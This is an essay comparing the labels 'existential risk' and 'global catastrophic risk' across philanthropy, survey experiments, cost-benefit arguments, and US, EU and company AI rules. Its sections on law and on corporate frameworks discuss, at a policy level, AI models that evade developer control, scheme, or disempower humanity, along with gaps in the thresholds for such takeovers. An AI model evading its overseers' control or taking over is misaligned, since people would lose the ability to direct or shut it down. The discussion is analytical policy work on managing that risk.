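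The broader approach is easier to see within the AI programme. In 2016 Karnofsky emphasised misuse as well as accidents, and hoped that policy experts would study how governments should respond to both. In 2025 staff said on LessWrong that their priorities overlapped with those of someone who thinks loss of control overwhelmingly outweighs every other risk and benefit, but were not the same. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* accordingly lists technical research, governance, training for new researchers, and projects for a world in which transformative AI arrives soon. A donor who thought AI would almost certainly either kill everyone or do little lasting harm would have less reason to spread the money so widely.

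## Donors, funds and the effect of the name

Private donors were paying for work under both names before Open Philanthropy made its first AI grant in 2015. Few explained why they preferred one name to the other. Most seem to have backed a particular person, or worried about a particular hazard, and accepted whatever name the institute already had.

### Money for existential risk

James Martin, whose gift to Oxford launched the Future of Humanity Institute, also wrote *The Meaning of the 21st Century*. *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity* (Baum, 2015) lists the book among works that can make people care about the far future more through emotion than calculation, because it gives readers a vivid sense that people alive today could affect the whole course of human history.

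MIRI started with a small group of private donors. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, identify the technology investor Peter Thiel as its lead donor. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became the company's first investor. Thiel therefore funded both early warnings about superhuman AI and the first company that openly set out to build AI with general, human-level abilities.

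Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has a similar double role. In 2012 Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees, and later became an early investor in Anthropic. The centre has never kept strictly to its name. Its researchers have published on biodiversity loss and high-yield farming, and in 2016 and 2018 it held a "Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk". Tallinn is also the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives much of its money to AI safety and has neither label in its name.

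Two of the largest private donors to work on existential risk gave to the Future of Life Institute, which uses neither label in its name. Elon Musk gave it $10 million, and in 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum network, gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million at the time.

### Money for global catastrophic risk

Baum co-founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011 and, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025), was still its executive director in May 2025. His 2015 paper sorts the hazards into eight groups: environmental change, emerging technologies, large-scale violence, pandemics, natural disasters, physics experiments, encounters with extraterrestrials, and unknowns. AI is only one of four examples under emerging technologies. But Baum uses "global catastrophic risk" for threats that could alter civilisation's course over thousands of years or more,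 so his subject is close to Bostrom's.

In 2012 László Szombatfalvy, a Hungarian-born Swedish investor, used 500 million kronor to set up the Global Challenges Foundation, which commissioned the 2016 report with the threshold of a tenth of humanity. Szombatfalvy was most worried about climate change, other environmental damage and weapons of mass destruction, and thought existing international institutions could not deal with them. The foundation later offered $5 million in prizes for better models of global governance. Szombatfalvy is perhaps the clearest case of a donor whose concerns fit "global catastrophic risk" better than "existential risk".

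Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, announced a fund for global catastrophic risks in October 2022. The fund's page, *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, uses nearly all the field's terms. It lists "existential risks" such as war between great powers, engineered pandemics and advanced AI, then calls the same dangers "global catastrophic risks" that could kill hundreds of millions of people alive today. It also says the fund will tackle "far-future threats". Founders Pledge has a separate fund for climate change.

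The Founders Pledge fund's grants are quite unlike Coefficient Giving's. The three most recent, from October 2026, total $250,000, and all concern how a crisis might lead to nuclear war: $100,000 for talks on AI and nuclear weapons, $80,000 for a study of how conflict in space might escalate, and $70,000 to assess a neutral centre for tracking objects in orbit. Donors have also given directly on the fund managers' advice, including $2.5 million in January 2024 for a Carnegie Endowment project called "Averting Armageddon". Founders Pledge looks for work that other funders neglect, and this explains the emphasis on nuclear war at least as well as the label does.

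### A longtermist fund changes its name

Longview Philanthropy, which advises major donors, had "existential risk reduction" as one of its three focus areas in 2021 and early 2022, according to the EA Forum's entry *Longview Philanthropy*. In August 2022, Longview and the pledge organisation Giving What We Can started a fund open to the public. Their *Announcing the Longtermism Fund* described it as being for donors who wanted to support longtermist work.

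The fund kept the name for a little over a year before becoming the Emerging Challenges Fund in November 2023. Giving What We Can told earlier donors that the change would not materially affect the fund's grantmaking. The main practical difference was that Longview would now publish the grant reports itself. Giving What We Can had stepped back so it could judge more impartially whether to recommend the fund. This explains the new management, but not why the fund dropped "longtermism" from its name.

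The description changed too. In 2024 Giving What We Can said on its page for donors that the fund worked to safeguard the long-term future by reducing "existential and catastrophic risks". By 2026 it used wording closer to that of defence policy, "global security risks from emerging technologies".

The grants in the fund's 2024 report fit all these descriptions fairly well. They came to about $1.29 million:

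| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Six European civil society groups | $733,000 | Emergency support for work on the EU's AI Act |
| Council on Strategic Risks | $210,000 | Deterrence without nuclear weapons |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | $150,000 | Technical experts in government |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $150,000 | Advice on biosecurity and AI policy |
| Pacific Forum | $50,000 | Unofficial talks between the United States and China |

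At least 57% of the money went to AI. A longtermist could support every one of these grants, and so could someone who only wanted to avoid a war or a badly regulated technology in the next 20 years.

Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund. Over four years, more than 2,000 donors gave through the fund, and it granted more than $3.5 million, very roughly $1,750 per donor. Longview says in *Emerging Challenges Fund* that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained attention, and that Longview is better at advising major donors. It doesn't attribute the closure to the term "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk".

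Longview Philanthropy has named its other funds, the Frontier AI Fund and the Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund, after hazards. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work whose figures are partly compiled by machine, the Frontier AI Fund raised $13 million in its first nine months, and Longview has directed over $140 million in all, at least $89 million of it to AI. These figures are not good evidence that naming a hazard raises more money, because small donors gave to one fund while much richer ones could give to the other, and interest in AI was growing quickly.

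Giving What We Can also renamed one of its cause areas, from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks". It wanted a category that included existential risk and that donors could support whether they hoped to protect future generations or feared a disaster in the next few decades. It said public relations had not been the motive, and it would still recommend projects that made sense only to longtermists.

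The two labels can also overlap within a single grant. Open Philanthropy recommended $1.5 million over two years to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* reproduces the grant text, which gives the purpose as student education about global catastrophic risks. The two professors who received the grant, Stephen Luby and Paul Edwards, taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction", a title that uses neither label. They planned to spend the money on fellowships, research, careers, speakers and support for staff.

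### The case for talking about the near term

Baum accepts the argument that people should prevent catastrophes for the sake of the far future, but thinks few people will act on it. He cites a survey by Johannesson and Johansson (1996), in which people discounted lives saved 20 years later by 25% a year, and those saved 100 years later by 8% a year. At those rates, saving one person today is worth as much as saving about 87 people in 20 years or about 2,200 in a century, and lives in the year 10,000 count for almost nothing.

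Baum proposes two other ways to persuade them. One is to point out that nearly all the known hazards could strike soon, apart from a few such as the gradual warming of the Sun. The other is to look for measures that have separate benefits. Better public health systems save lives in ordinary outbreaks, and efficient buildings cut costs as well as emissions. A government can add such measures to its existing work, much as a town plans for storm surges when it designs its streets. Baum concludes that people could probably reduce a large majority of the total risk without mentioning the far future. He bases this judgement on a survey of possible actions and calls for research to quantify it.

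In 2022 two writers in the effective altruism movement made the case more bluntly. Scott Alexander's *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* objects to introducing people to AI risk by first asking them to value their descendants in the year 30,000 as much as themselves. Alexander cites a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2052. If such a system might kill everyone, a reader under 50 has a personal reason to worry. Alexander prefers the label "existential risk" to "longtermism" because it starts with the danger and leaves out the philosophy.

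Neel Nanda's *Post 45* (2022) reduces the argument to two claims: AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within Nanda's lifetime, and biological threats have at least a 0.1% chance. With 8 billion people alive, these probabilities come to at least 80 million and 8 million expected deaths. Nanda, who works on AI safety, is sceptical of adding up the welfare of everyone who might ever live and doesn't really identify as a longtermist, but thinks this disagreement has almost no practical consequences.

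Nanda uses the slogan "x-risk", short for existential risk, but the argument hardly depends on the concept. Nanda concedes that the case for expecting a disaster that kills almost everyone, or a collapse that might not be permanent, is much stronger than the case for expecting literal extinction. Nanda doesn't much mind the difference, though a longtermist would care about it a great deal. One would expect this reasoning from someone who preferred the term "global catastrophic risk".

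Alexander also looks for cases where longtermists and thoughtful short-termists would disagree. Suppose a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or remove a 1% chance of a nuclear war that kills 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only people alive at the time. A longtermist would strongly prefer to prevent the war, because the war would also prevent all later generations from existing. But nobody can offer the first option, and Alexander thinks real choices of this kind are rare.

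### Goals and means

MacAskill replied to Alexander that a movement should promote what it fundamentally believes, because people who learn only the means to its goals may make bad choices when circumstances change. People told to eat less meat for their health, for example, may swap beef for chicken, which harms more animals. Likewise, if AI progress slowed and the near-term danger faded, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives might leave, while longtermists would look for the next best way to protect the future.

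His most interesting example concerns people who hear how important AI is but don't care about distant generations. They might decide that development should go faster, because AI could cure diseases and greatly lengthen their own lives, and the risk of disaster is small in comparison. Suppose a 70-year-old thinks that advanced AI would probably add decades to life and has a 2% chance of killing everyone. Waiting ten years to halve that risk would be a bad choice for this person, who might die first. A longtermist who accepts the same facts about AI would want to wait, because a ten-year delay matters very little compared with a one-point fall in the chance of extinction.

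One commenter answered that few people who accept the arguments about AI risk refuse to work on it for lack of concern about future people, and that insisting on the philosophy may drive away some who would have helped. This is a good point about recruitment, but it doesn't address the 70-year-old, who fully understands the risk.

MacAskill did not want to drop "existential risk" either. He suggested trying several messages to see which worked with whom, since people who know a subject well are bad at guessing how it sounds to newcomers. Another reader disliked this way of talking because it treated ideas as things to spread rather than claims to argue for.

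### How far ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes

Shulman and Thornley (2024) make the most detailed near-term case in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Shulman was by then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, and Elliott Thornley was a philosopher at Oxford. They use American agencies' standard method for deciding whether a safety measure is worth its cost. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, a far higher threshold than the tenth of humanity in the 2016 report.

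They first estimate the danger by combining Ord's figures of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war, which gives a risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

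They then list measures such as better protective equipment, vaccines for the most threatening families of virus, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points.
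2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion.

The benefit exceeds the cost even though the calculation ignores everyone outside the United States. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a cut of 0.5 points, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

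The weakest number is the cut of 0.1 percentage points. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine many worlds consistent with what people know today, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On the cautious assumptions, the package stops being worthwhile if the true figure is below about 0.06 points, which leaves little room for error. Their case for pandemic spending is stronger because it doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a disease that bad seems to come about once a century. Reducing its yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% would justify spending $32 billion a year.

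This method limits spending in a way that longtermism does not. Suppose a second $400 billion would cut the risk by only another 0.05 percentage points. On the cautious assumptions the benefit would be $323 billion, so a government should not spend the money. But if one in a hundred of these catastrophes would end humanity's future, and we count the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's estimate, the same spending would save an expected 50 billion lives at a cost of $8 each. A government that reasoned this way would keep spending long after its citizens wanted it to stop.

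Shulman and Thornley think voter opposition is a reason against using longtermism to set policy. A government that followed it strictly might pay scientists not to develop slightly risky technologies, or build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and voters would not accept cuts to pensions, medical care and parks to fund such measures. They argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would lower existential risk by almost as much, which is plausible if the cheapest measures provide most of the reduction.

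Some projects still need concern for the far future to justify them. Baum's examples include permanently isolating islands such as Japan and Britain to protect them from disease, giving up dangerous technologies altogether, and building refuges that don't depend on the Earth's surface. Shulman and Thornley call refuges a "pure longtermist good", because they do little for most people now alive but might help civilisation recover. Shulman and Thornley would have governments pay for such goods only to the extent that citizens are willing to fund them, perhaps after hearing the longtermist argument.

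Ord disagreed that concern about extinction must lead to extreme demands. People may think it especially bad for their own generation to end humanity, both because of the future and because of what they owe to the past. On many such views, the duty to prevent extinction is strong but not unlimited. Another objection was that cost-benefit analysis may persuade civil servants but bores voters and politicians. Shulman and Thornley answered that they were proposing a test for deciding which measures to fund, and that campaigners could use other arguments, including longtermist ones, to get those measures adopted.

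### Experiments on extinction and on the names

In 2019 the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether people share Parfit's view that the last deaths matter most. Their 2,507 participants came from the British public, the American public and British students. In the main comparison, participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

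Only 23% chose the second difference, so most people disagreed with Parfit, as he had expected. The share rose to 44% when the victims were zebras, and to 47% when the disaster sterilised people without killing them. More people also found extinction uniquely bad when the researchers asked them to think about the long-term consequences, and most did when the researchers told them that the survivors of the smaller disaster would build a very good world. Participants seem to have focused on the immediate deaths until something drew their attention elsewhere.

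This suggests that a campaigner loses little by talking about catastrophe instead of extinction, because most people, without further prompting, see the extra deaths as making the outcome worse but not different in kind. It also suggests that the longtermist argument can persuade people who hear it in full, though they can't get the full argument from a name.

The names themselves were not tested until later. *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, a funding proposal on Manifund, criticised the debate over labels as largely speculative. Donors on Manifund, a site where people fund charitable projects, paid for the experiments, and Open Philanthropy added money. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works mainly on effective altruist causes, reported the results in *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism* (2024).

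The experiment most relevant to the two labels involved about 2,100 American adults. One group of 690 saw only names, a second of 696 saw only descriptions, and a third of 710 saw both. Participants rated how much they liked each item on a seven-point scale. "Existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" had the same description, a field that tries to reduce threats such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology.

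When participants saw only the names, they rated "global catastrophic risk reduction" highly, just below "effective giving" and "high impact giving". They liked it significantly more than "existential security", and liked "existential risk reduction" significantly more than "longtermism". Neither result directly compares the two main labels. After participants read a description, their ratings of almost everything except longtermism rose. Many had been neutral when they saw only the names, probably because they didn't know what the names meant.

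In a second experiment, about 1,200 British adults rated names together with descriptions. The names included global catastrophic risk but not existential risk. The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen person would rate AI safety above the item in that row, where 50% means no difference.

| Item | Mean rating out of 7 | Chance of rating AI safety higher |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6.00 | |
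| Global catastrophic risk reduction | 5.95 | 51% |
| Effective giving | 5.65 | 61% |
| Longtermism | 4.75 | 78% |

Global catastrophic risk reduction was also the subject people most wanted to learn about, with AI safety close behind and longtermism last. The descriptions may explain much of longtermism's poor result, because its description mentioned effects hundreds or thousands of years away, while the one for global catastrophic risk reduction named concrete dangers.

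The evidence that the broader label does better than "existential risk" is weaker. In a reply to Alexander, MacAskill mentioned earlier tests by Rethink Priorities in which "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did a fair amount better than "existential risk". A reader looked for those results on the organisation's website and could not find them.

Mentioning the end of humanity does not always put people off. In another of the 2024 experiments, with about 1,400 Americans, Rethink Priorities compared mild and more controversial descriptions of each cause. People liked pandemic preparedness about equally whether or not its description mentioned the possible destruction of humanity. Covid-19 may have made mentioning it sound less alarmist.

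These pilot studies were large enough to detect only fairly big differences. Most participants rated several items side by side, which may have led them to make comparisons that someone who sees one charity's advertisement would not make. Rethink Priorities planned to test realistic advertisements next and to see whether people would join a mailing list.

None of these experiments measured donations, and people can say they like a name on a survey without giving any money. No published study seems to have tested whether either label raises more money. The samples also represented the general public, whereas most of the money in this field has come from a handful of very rich people, who usually have advisers and hours of conversation to inform their decisions.

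Guesses are a poor substitute for such a study. Rethink Priorities used the forecasting site Manifold to ask six questions about its results, and forecasters got four of them wrong. For instance, they expected the British public to prefer effective altruism to global catastrophic risk reduction, but the reverse was true.

Some campaigners would avoid both labels. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that public campaigns about AI should focus on everyday harms, such as those to jobs, relationships and mental health, because these can create political demand for regulation that also reduces larger risks. This may be good advice for winning votes, but a fund that pays for nuclear diplomacy or vaccine research could hardly describe its work in terms of everyday harms.

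### Does a softer name hide a narrower aim?

Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, makes a broader accusation in *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of 'Doing Good'* (2023). Gleiberman argues that from the beginning effective altruism presented itself to the public and new recruits as a movement against global poverty, while its core members were already concerned with AI, existential risk and the transhumanist ideas of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. On this account, the movement's apparent late turn to longtermism was only the point at which outsiders noticed it.

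One could also suspect that the label "global catastrophic risk" is for show. The Longtermism Fund took a blander name but kept making the same kind of grants, as one would expect if the name were for show. Open Philanthropy also used the broader label while concentrating on AI and engineered pandemics.

But the people who changed these names mostly did so in public. Longview and Giving What We Can wrote to donors about the change, and Giving What We Can explained that its new category was meant to include longtermist projects. Rethink Priorities said in its report that advocates should not tell people what they want to hear or disguise their real beliefs, and that testing could help them explain those beliefs clearly. Someone can also hold the broader view sincerely. Nanda works on AI safety without being much of a longtermist, so a label that doesn't imply longtermism describes Nanda's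 motives more accurately.

A fair test is whether donors would object if they saw the full list of grants. Someone who gave to the Emerging Challenges Fund to reduce security risks from technology would probably be content with work on AI law and nuclear deterrence. A donor to a catastrophic-risk fund might object if it spent heavily on refuges, which would do little for the donor's own grandchildren. The two kinds of donor have different aims in that case, and a fund that wants support from both ought to say which aim it will follow.

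### Whose values?

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the field has a more fundamental problem than its name. They call its dominant outlook the "techno-utopian approach" and say it combines transhumanism, a utilitarianism that adds up everyone's welfare, and a strong form of longtermism. They object that a small and unrepresentative group holds these views, and that it is undemocratic to base the study of everyone's survival on them. They also reported that senior colleagues had tried to stop them publishing, for fear that criticism of leading effective altruists would cost people their funding.

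Some of the evidence supports them. In the main comparison of the 2019 experiments, three-quarters of the participants did not share the judgement that Bostrom's case relies on. Campos and Schiff describe the movement against extreme AI risk as led by elites, close to its major donors and shaped by transhumanism. They contrast it with mass movements such as those for animal welfare or the climate.

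Torres makes the charge more harshly in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, which treats longtermism as a secular religion that serves the preferences of elites. It opens with Tallinn's 2020 remark that climate change "is not going to be an existential risk unless there's a runaway scenario". Torres finds this perplexing, but it follows from the usual definition if humanity would recover from anything short of runaway warming, and it doesn't imply that climate change is harmless. When a fund spends only on existential risks, though, a donor could easily mistake "not existential" for "not important". Under the broader label, Tallinn could have called severe warming a catastrophe and still said it would probably not end civilisation.

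Shulman and Thornley's work partly answers Cremer and Kemp. If ordinary concern for people now alive justifies most of the same projects, those projects don't depend on unusual values, even if such values first led researchers to them. But cost-benefit analysis also depends on value judgments. It counts benefits to Americans and leaves out most of the people who would die, unless a government chooses to include them. It also relies on risk estimates from a small group of researchers, including Ord.

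A fund could adopt the broader label, "global catastrophic risk", and still let the same few donors and advisers decide which risks matter and how much to give up to reduce them.

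## The two labels in law and in AI companies' documents

In December 2022 the United States put both labels into law with the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which was part of a large defence bill. Most of the American rules that followed deal only with AI. Their drafters kept the word "catastrophic" but dropped "global", and set the threshold for a catastrophe far below what earlier writers on the subject had in mind.

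### The 2022 Act

Congress defined the two terms separately. In the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes, existential risk means "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". Global catastrophic risk means the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". An earlier version of the bill used the words "harm, set back, or destroy", according to ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022). The omission of "destroy" probably makes little difference, since anything that destroyed civilisation would also harm it.

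The first definition is much narrower than Bostrom's and matches what Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call extinction risk. Under the Act, a permanent world dictatorship or an AI takeover that leaves people alive is not an existential risk, though either could be a global catastrophic risk. The second definition has no minimum number of deaths and doesn't require the damage to last, so a severe worldwide depression might also qualify.

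The Act's loosest term is the combined one, "global catastrophic and existential threats", which includes threats that might cause the "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". Federal law elsewhere defines critical infrastructure as systems vital to the United States, so a long American blackout could apparently qualify even if it affected no other country.

Congress's examples of these threats were severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe changes to the climate, and threats from "emerging technologies". Congress did not name AI. It told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to assess the risks with officials from more than a dozen other bodies, including the Treasury, NASA and the Geological Survey. This closely resembles the programme of the 2008 volume, whose editors wanted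 somebody to compare the dangers instead of studying each one alone.

Supporters of the legislation used the labels loosely. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, welcomed it in an article called *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, although the Act's title contains the broader term and most of the hazards the Act lists are unlikely to kill everyone.

### How RAND treated AI

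RAND, a large American research organisation, did the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security. RAND (2024) covered six hazards, with AI alone in place of "emerging technologies". Pielke points out in *Global Existential Risks* that the pandemic category included diseases made with synthetic biology, so engineered organisms were still covered. Nanotechnology weapons, which had tied with AI for the highest extinction estimate in Oxford's 2008 survey, had no category of their own.

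For AI, as for asteroids and supervolcanoes, the Act called for an assessment of how likely the hazard was, how bad it could be, and whether the risk would rise or fall over the next ten years. But an asteroid does its damage in one way, while RAND's chapter on AI covers how the technology might contribute to nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage, and the breakdown of governments, economies and infrastructure. Much of the risk from AI is therefore a change in other risks, which makes it hard to rank AI separately, as forecasters in 2026 also found.

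One heading in the chapter, "global human disempowerment", doesn't overlap with the other hazards. People could lose control of their future to machines without dying out. That might be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but not by the one Congress had adopted. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) used the statutory distinction, describing risks that could set back civilisation and adding that some "even raise the specter of human extinction".

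The Act requires a new report only every ten years, which is sensible for supervolcanoes but far too long for AI. The next report isn't due until the end of 2033.

### The statement of 2023

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside other "societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. The hundreds of signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

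The statement grouped AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which are both on the Act's list. But it mentioned extinction only in connection with AI, and used a phrase much nearer to "global catastrophic risk" for the other two. Forecasters make a similar distinction when they rank AI higher among causes of extinction than among causes of disasters with survivors. The statement gave no probabilities, though, and a signatory could have thought extinction very unlikely.

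The statement named AI and the worst outcome but placed no duty on anyone. The Act, which did not mention AI, required officials to write a report by a deadline and required nothing of AI companies.

### "Catastrophic risk" in AI law

California did so in September 2025 with Senate Bill 53, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

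- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The largest developers must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. No developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

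An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators had lowered it to more than 50 by the time of a later Assembly analysis, in September 2025, but kept the financial figure at $1 billion.

New York's original RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's text, dealt with "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damages. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it lacked "adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amendments she signed the following March bring the Act into line with California's law and take effect in January 2027. The New York State Senate's text of the amendments uses California's term, "catastrophic risk", and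 its thresholds.

Illinois has also passed a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A bill before the Illinois General Assembly and the first version of the federal FRONTIER Act, which Republican congressman Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, both repeat the same definition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds cyber weapons to the first category and excludes falls in share prices from property damage.

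The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, instead uses "systemic risk", a term from the EU's AI Act for large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The code lists four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss for a risk to count as systemic.

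| Document | Term | People | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008 | Global catastrophe | 10 million deaths | $10 trillion |
| US Act of 2022 | Global catastrophic risk | No figure | No figure |
| RAISE Act before amendment | Critical harm | 100 or more dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
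| RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion |
| EU code of practice | Systemic risk | No figure | No figure |

Fifty deaths is one 200,000th of the 2008 marker and far below the 10,000 deaths that Bostrom and Cirkovic gave as an example of a disaster too small to count. One death corresponds to $1 million of damage in the 2008 figures, whereas one death or serious injury corresponds to $20 million in California's.

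### Why the threshold is so low

A legislator who wants to prevent a disaster that kills 10 million people still has good reason to set the law's threshold at 50 deaths. Any model that might kill 10 million people might also kill more than 50, so the lower threshold covers nearly everything the higher one does, and it is much easier to prove that a model meets it. To enforce a rule about extinction, a regulator would have to convince a court that a particular model had a material chance of killing everyone, a question experts have argued about for years without agreeing. Under a rule about 50 deaths, the regulator needs only a plausible account of how one terrorist might use the model, or how one cyberattack might shut down a hospital network.

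An undefined term is also hard to apply. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, objects that the framework's provisions on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on "severe risk", a term the framework never defines. The commentary compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, which still had no settled definition of an incident serious enough to report four years after Congress passed it.

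California's law requires a state department to consider each year whether the definitions of frontier models and developers need updating, and to favour definitions that outsiders can check. This review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

The threshold of 50 deaths applies to risk, so a company has to assess a model before any harm occurs. It also has to report certain incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

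*Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the FRONTIER Act, offers a more cynical guess, that the drafters set the thresholds "as low as they think they can get away with". It welcomes the bill having thresholds at all. It also points out that the emergency powers and the standard for auditors apply where there is a catastrophic risk, so a higher threshold would give the government less power to act.

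### What the companies wrote

AI companies adopted similar terms for larger harms. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, used "catastrophic risks" for the risk of an AI model directly causing large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic kept the word "catastrophic" in the policy's third version, released in February 2026.

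OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, also used the word "catastrophic". It defined catastrophic risk as the risk of hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severe harm to many people, and explicitly included existential risk. The April 2025 revision instead uses "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That definition doesn't mention existential risk.

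Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses the term "severe harm". It relies mainly on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could cause such harm without precautions. The September 2025 version covers misuse and models that might undermine human control.

All these definitions cover extinction, since it would kill more than a few thousand people, but none makes it a separate category. They also suit the purpose of a company's framework better than a definition based on humanity's potential would, because an engineer can test whether a model helps a novice make a nerve agent but not whether it will harm humanity's prospects over the next million years.

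An AI system that might help someone kill 500 people falls below the companies' examples but well above the threshold in California's SB 53. A company that wrote its framework only around its own definition could therefore miss a risk that the law requires it to manage. However, the law lets each developer choose the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities.

### Is "catastrophic" a softer word?

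People who think AI may well kill everyone can object that a law about "catastrophic risk" puts the theft of $1.1 billion in the same category as human extinction. The findings and definitions in SB 53 do not mention extinction, and a voter who reads the law would not guess that some of the people building these systems had signed a statement about extinction. These critics also think the term draws attention to terrorists and hackers, when they see a machine that nobody can stop as the greater danger.

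The second part of the complaint is largely mistaken about the texts. California's legislators named "loss of control" in their findings, along with hacking and biological attacks, and a model that evades its developer's control is one of the three cases in the definition. California treats losing control of a model as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, but the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would make it reportable even without such harm.

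A 2025 federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, names the danger even more directly. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill's central term covers loss of control and "scheming behavior". But the term also covers serious harm to civil liberties and economic competition, so the more direct wording does not make the bill more focused on that danger.

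The other part of the complaint has more force, because the low threshold leaves some gaps that matter to anyone worried about existential risk:

- A takeover that killed nobody and damaged no property would not meet California's threshold, even if people never regained control.
- Harm has to come from a single incident. The gradual decline that Kasirzadeh describes, in which many smaller harms weaken society, would not count unless one of them was large enough alone.
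- Lawful activity by the federal government is exempt. If a government lawfully used AI to make its own power permanent, the result could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition without being a catastrophic risk under the law.

Treating everything above the threshold alike also gives a company no legal reason to worry more about the worst cases. The July version of the FRONTIER Act tries to address this with an expected-value test. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the "probability and magnitude" of both. This test makes the old philosophical dispute part of auditors' work.

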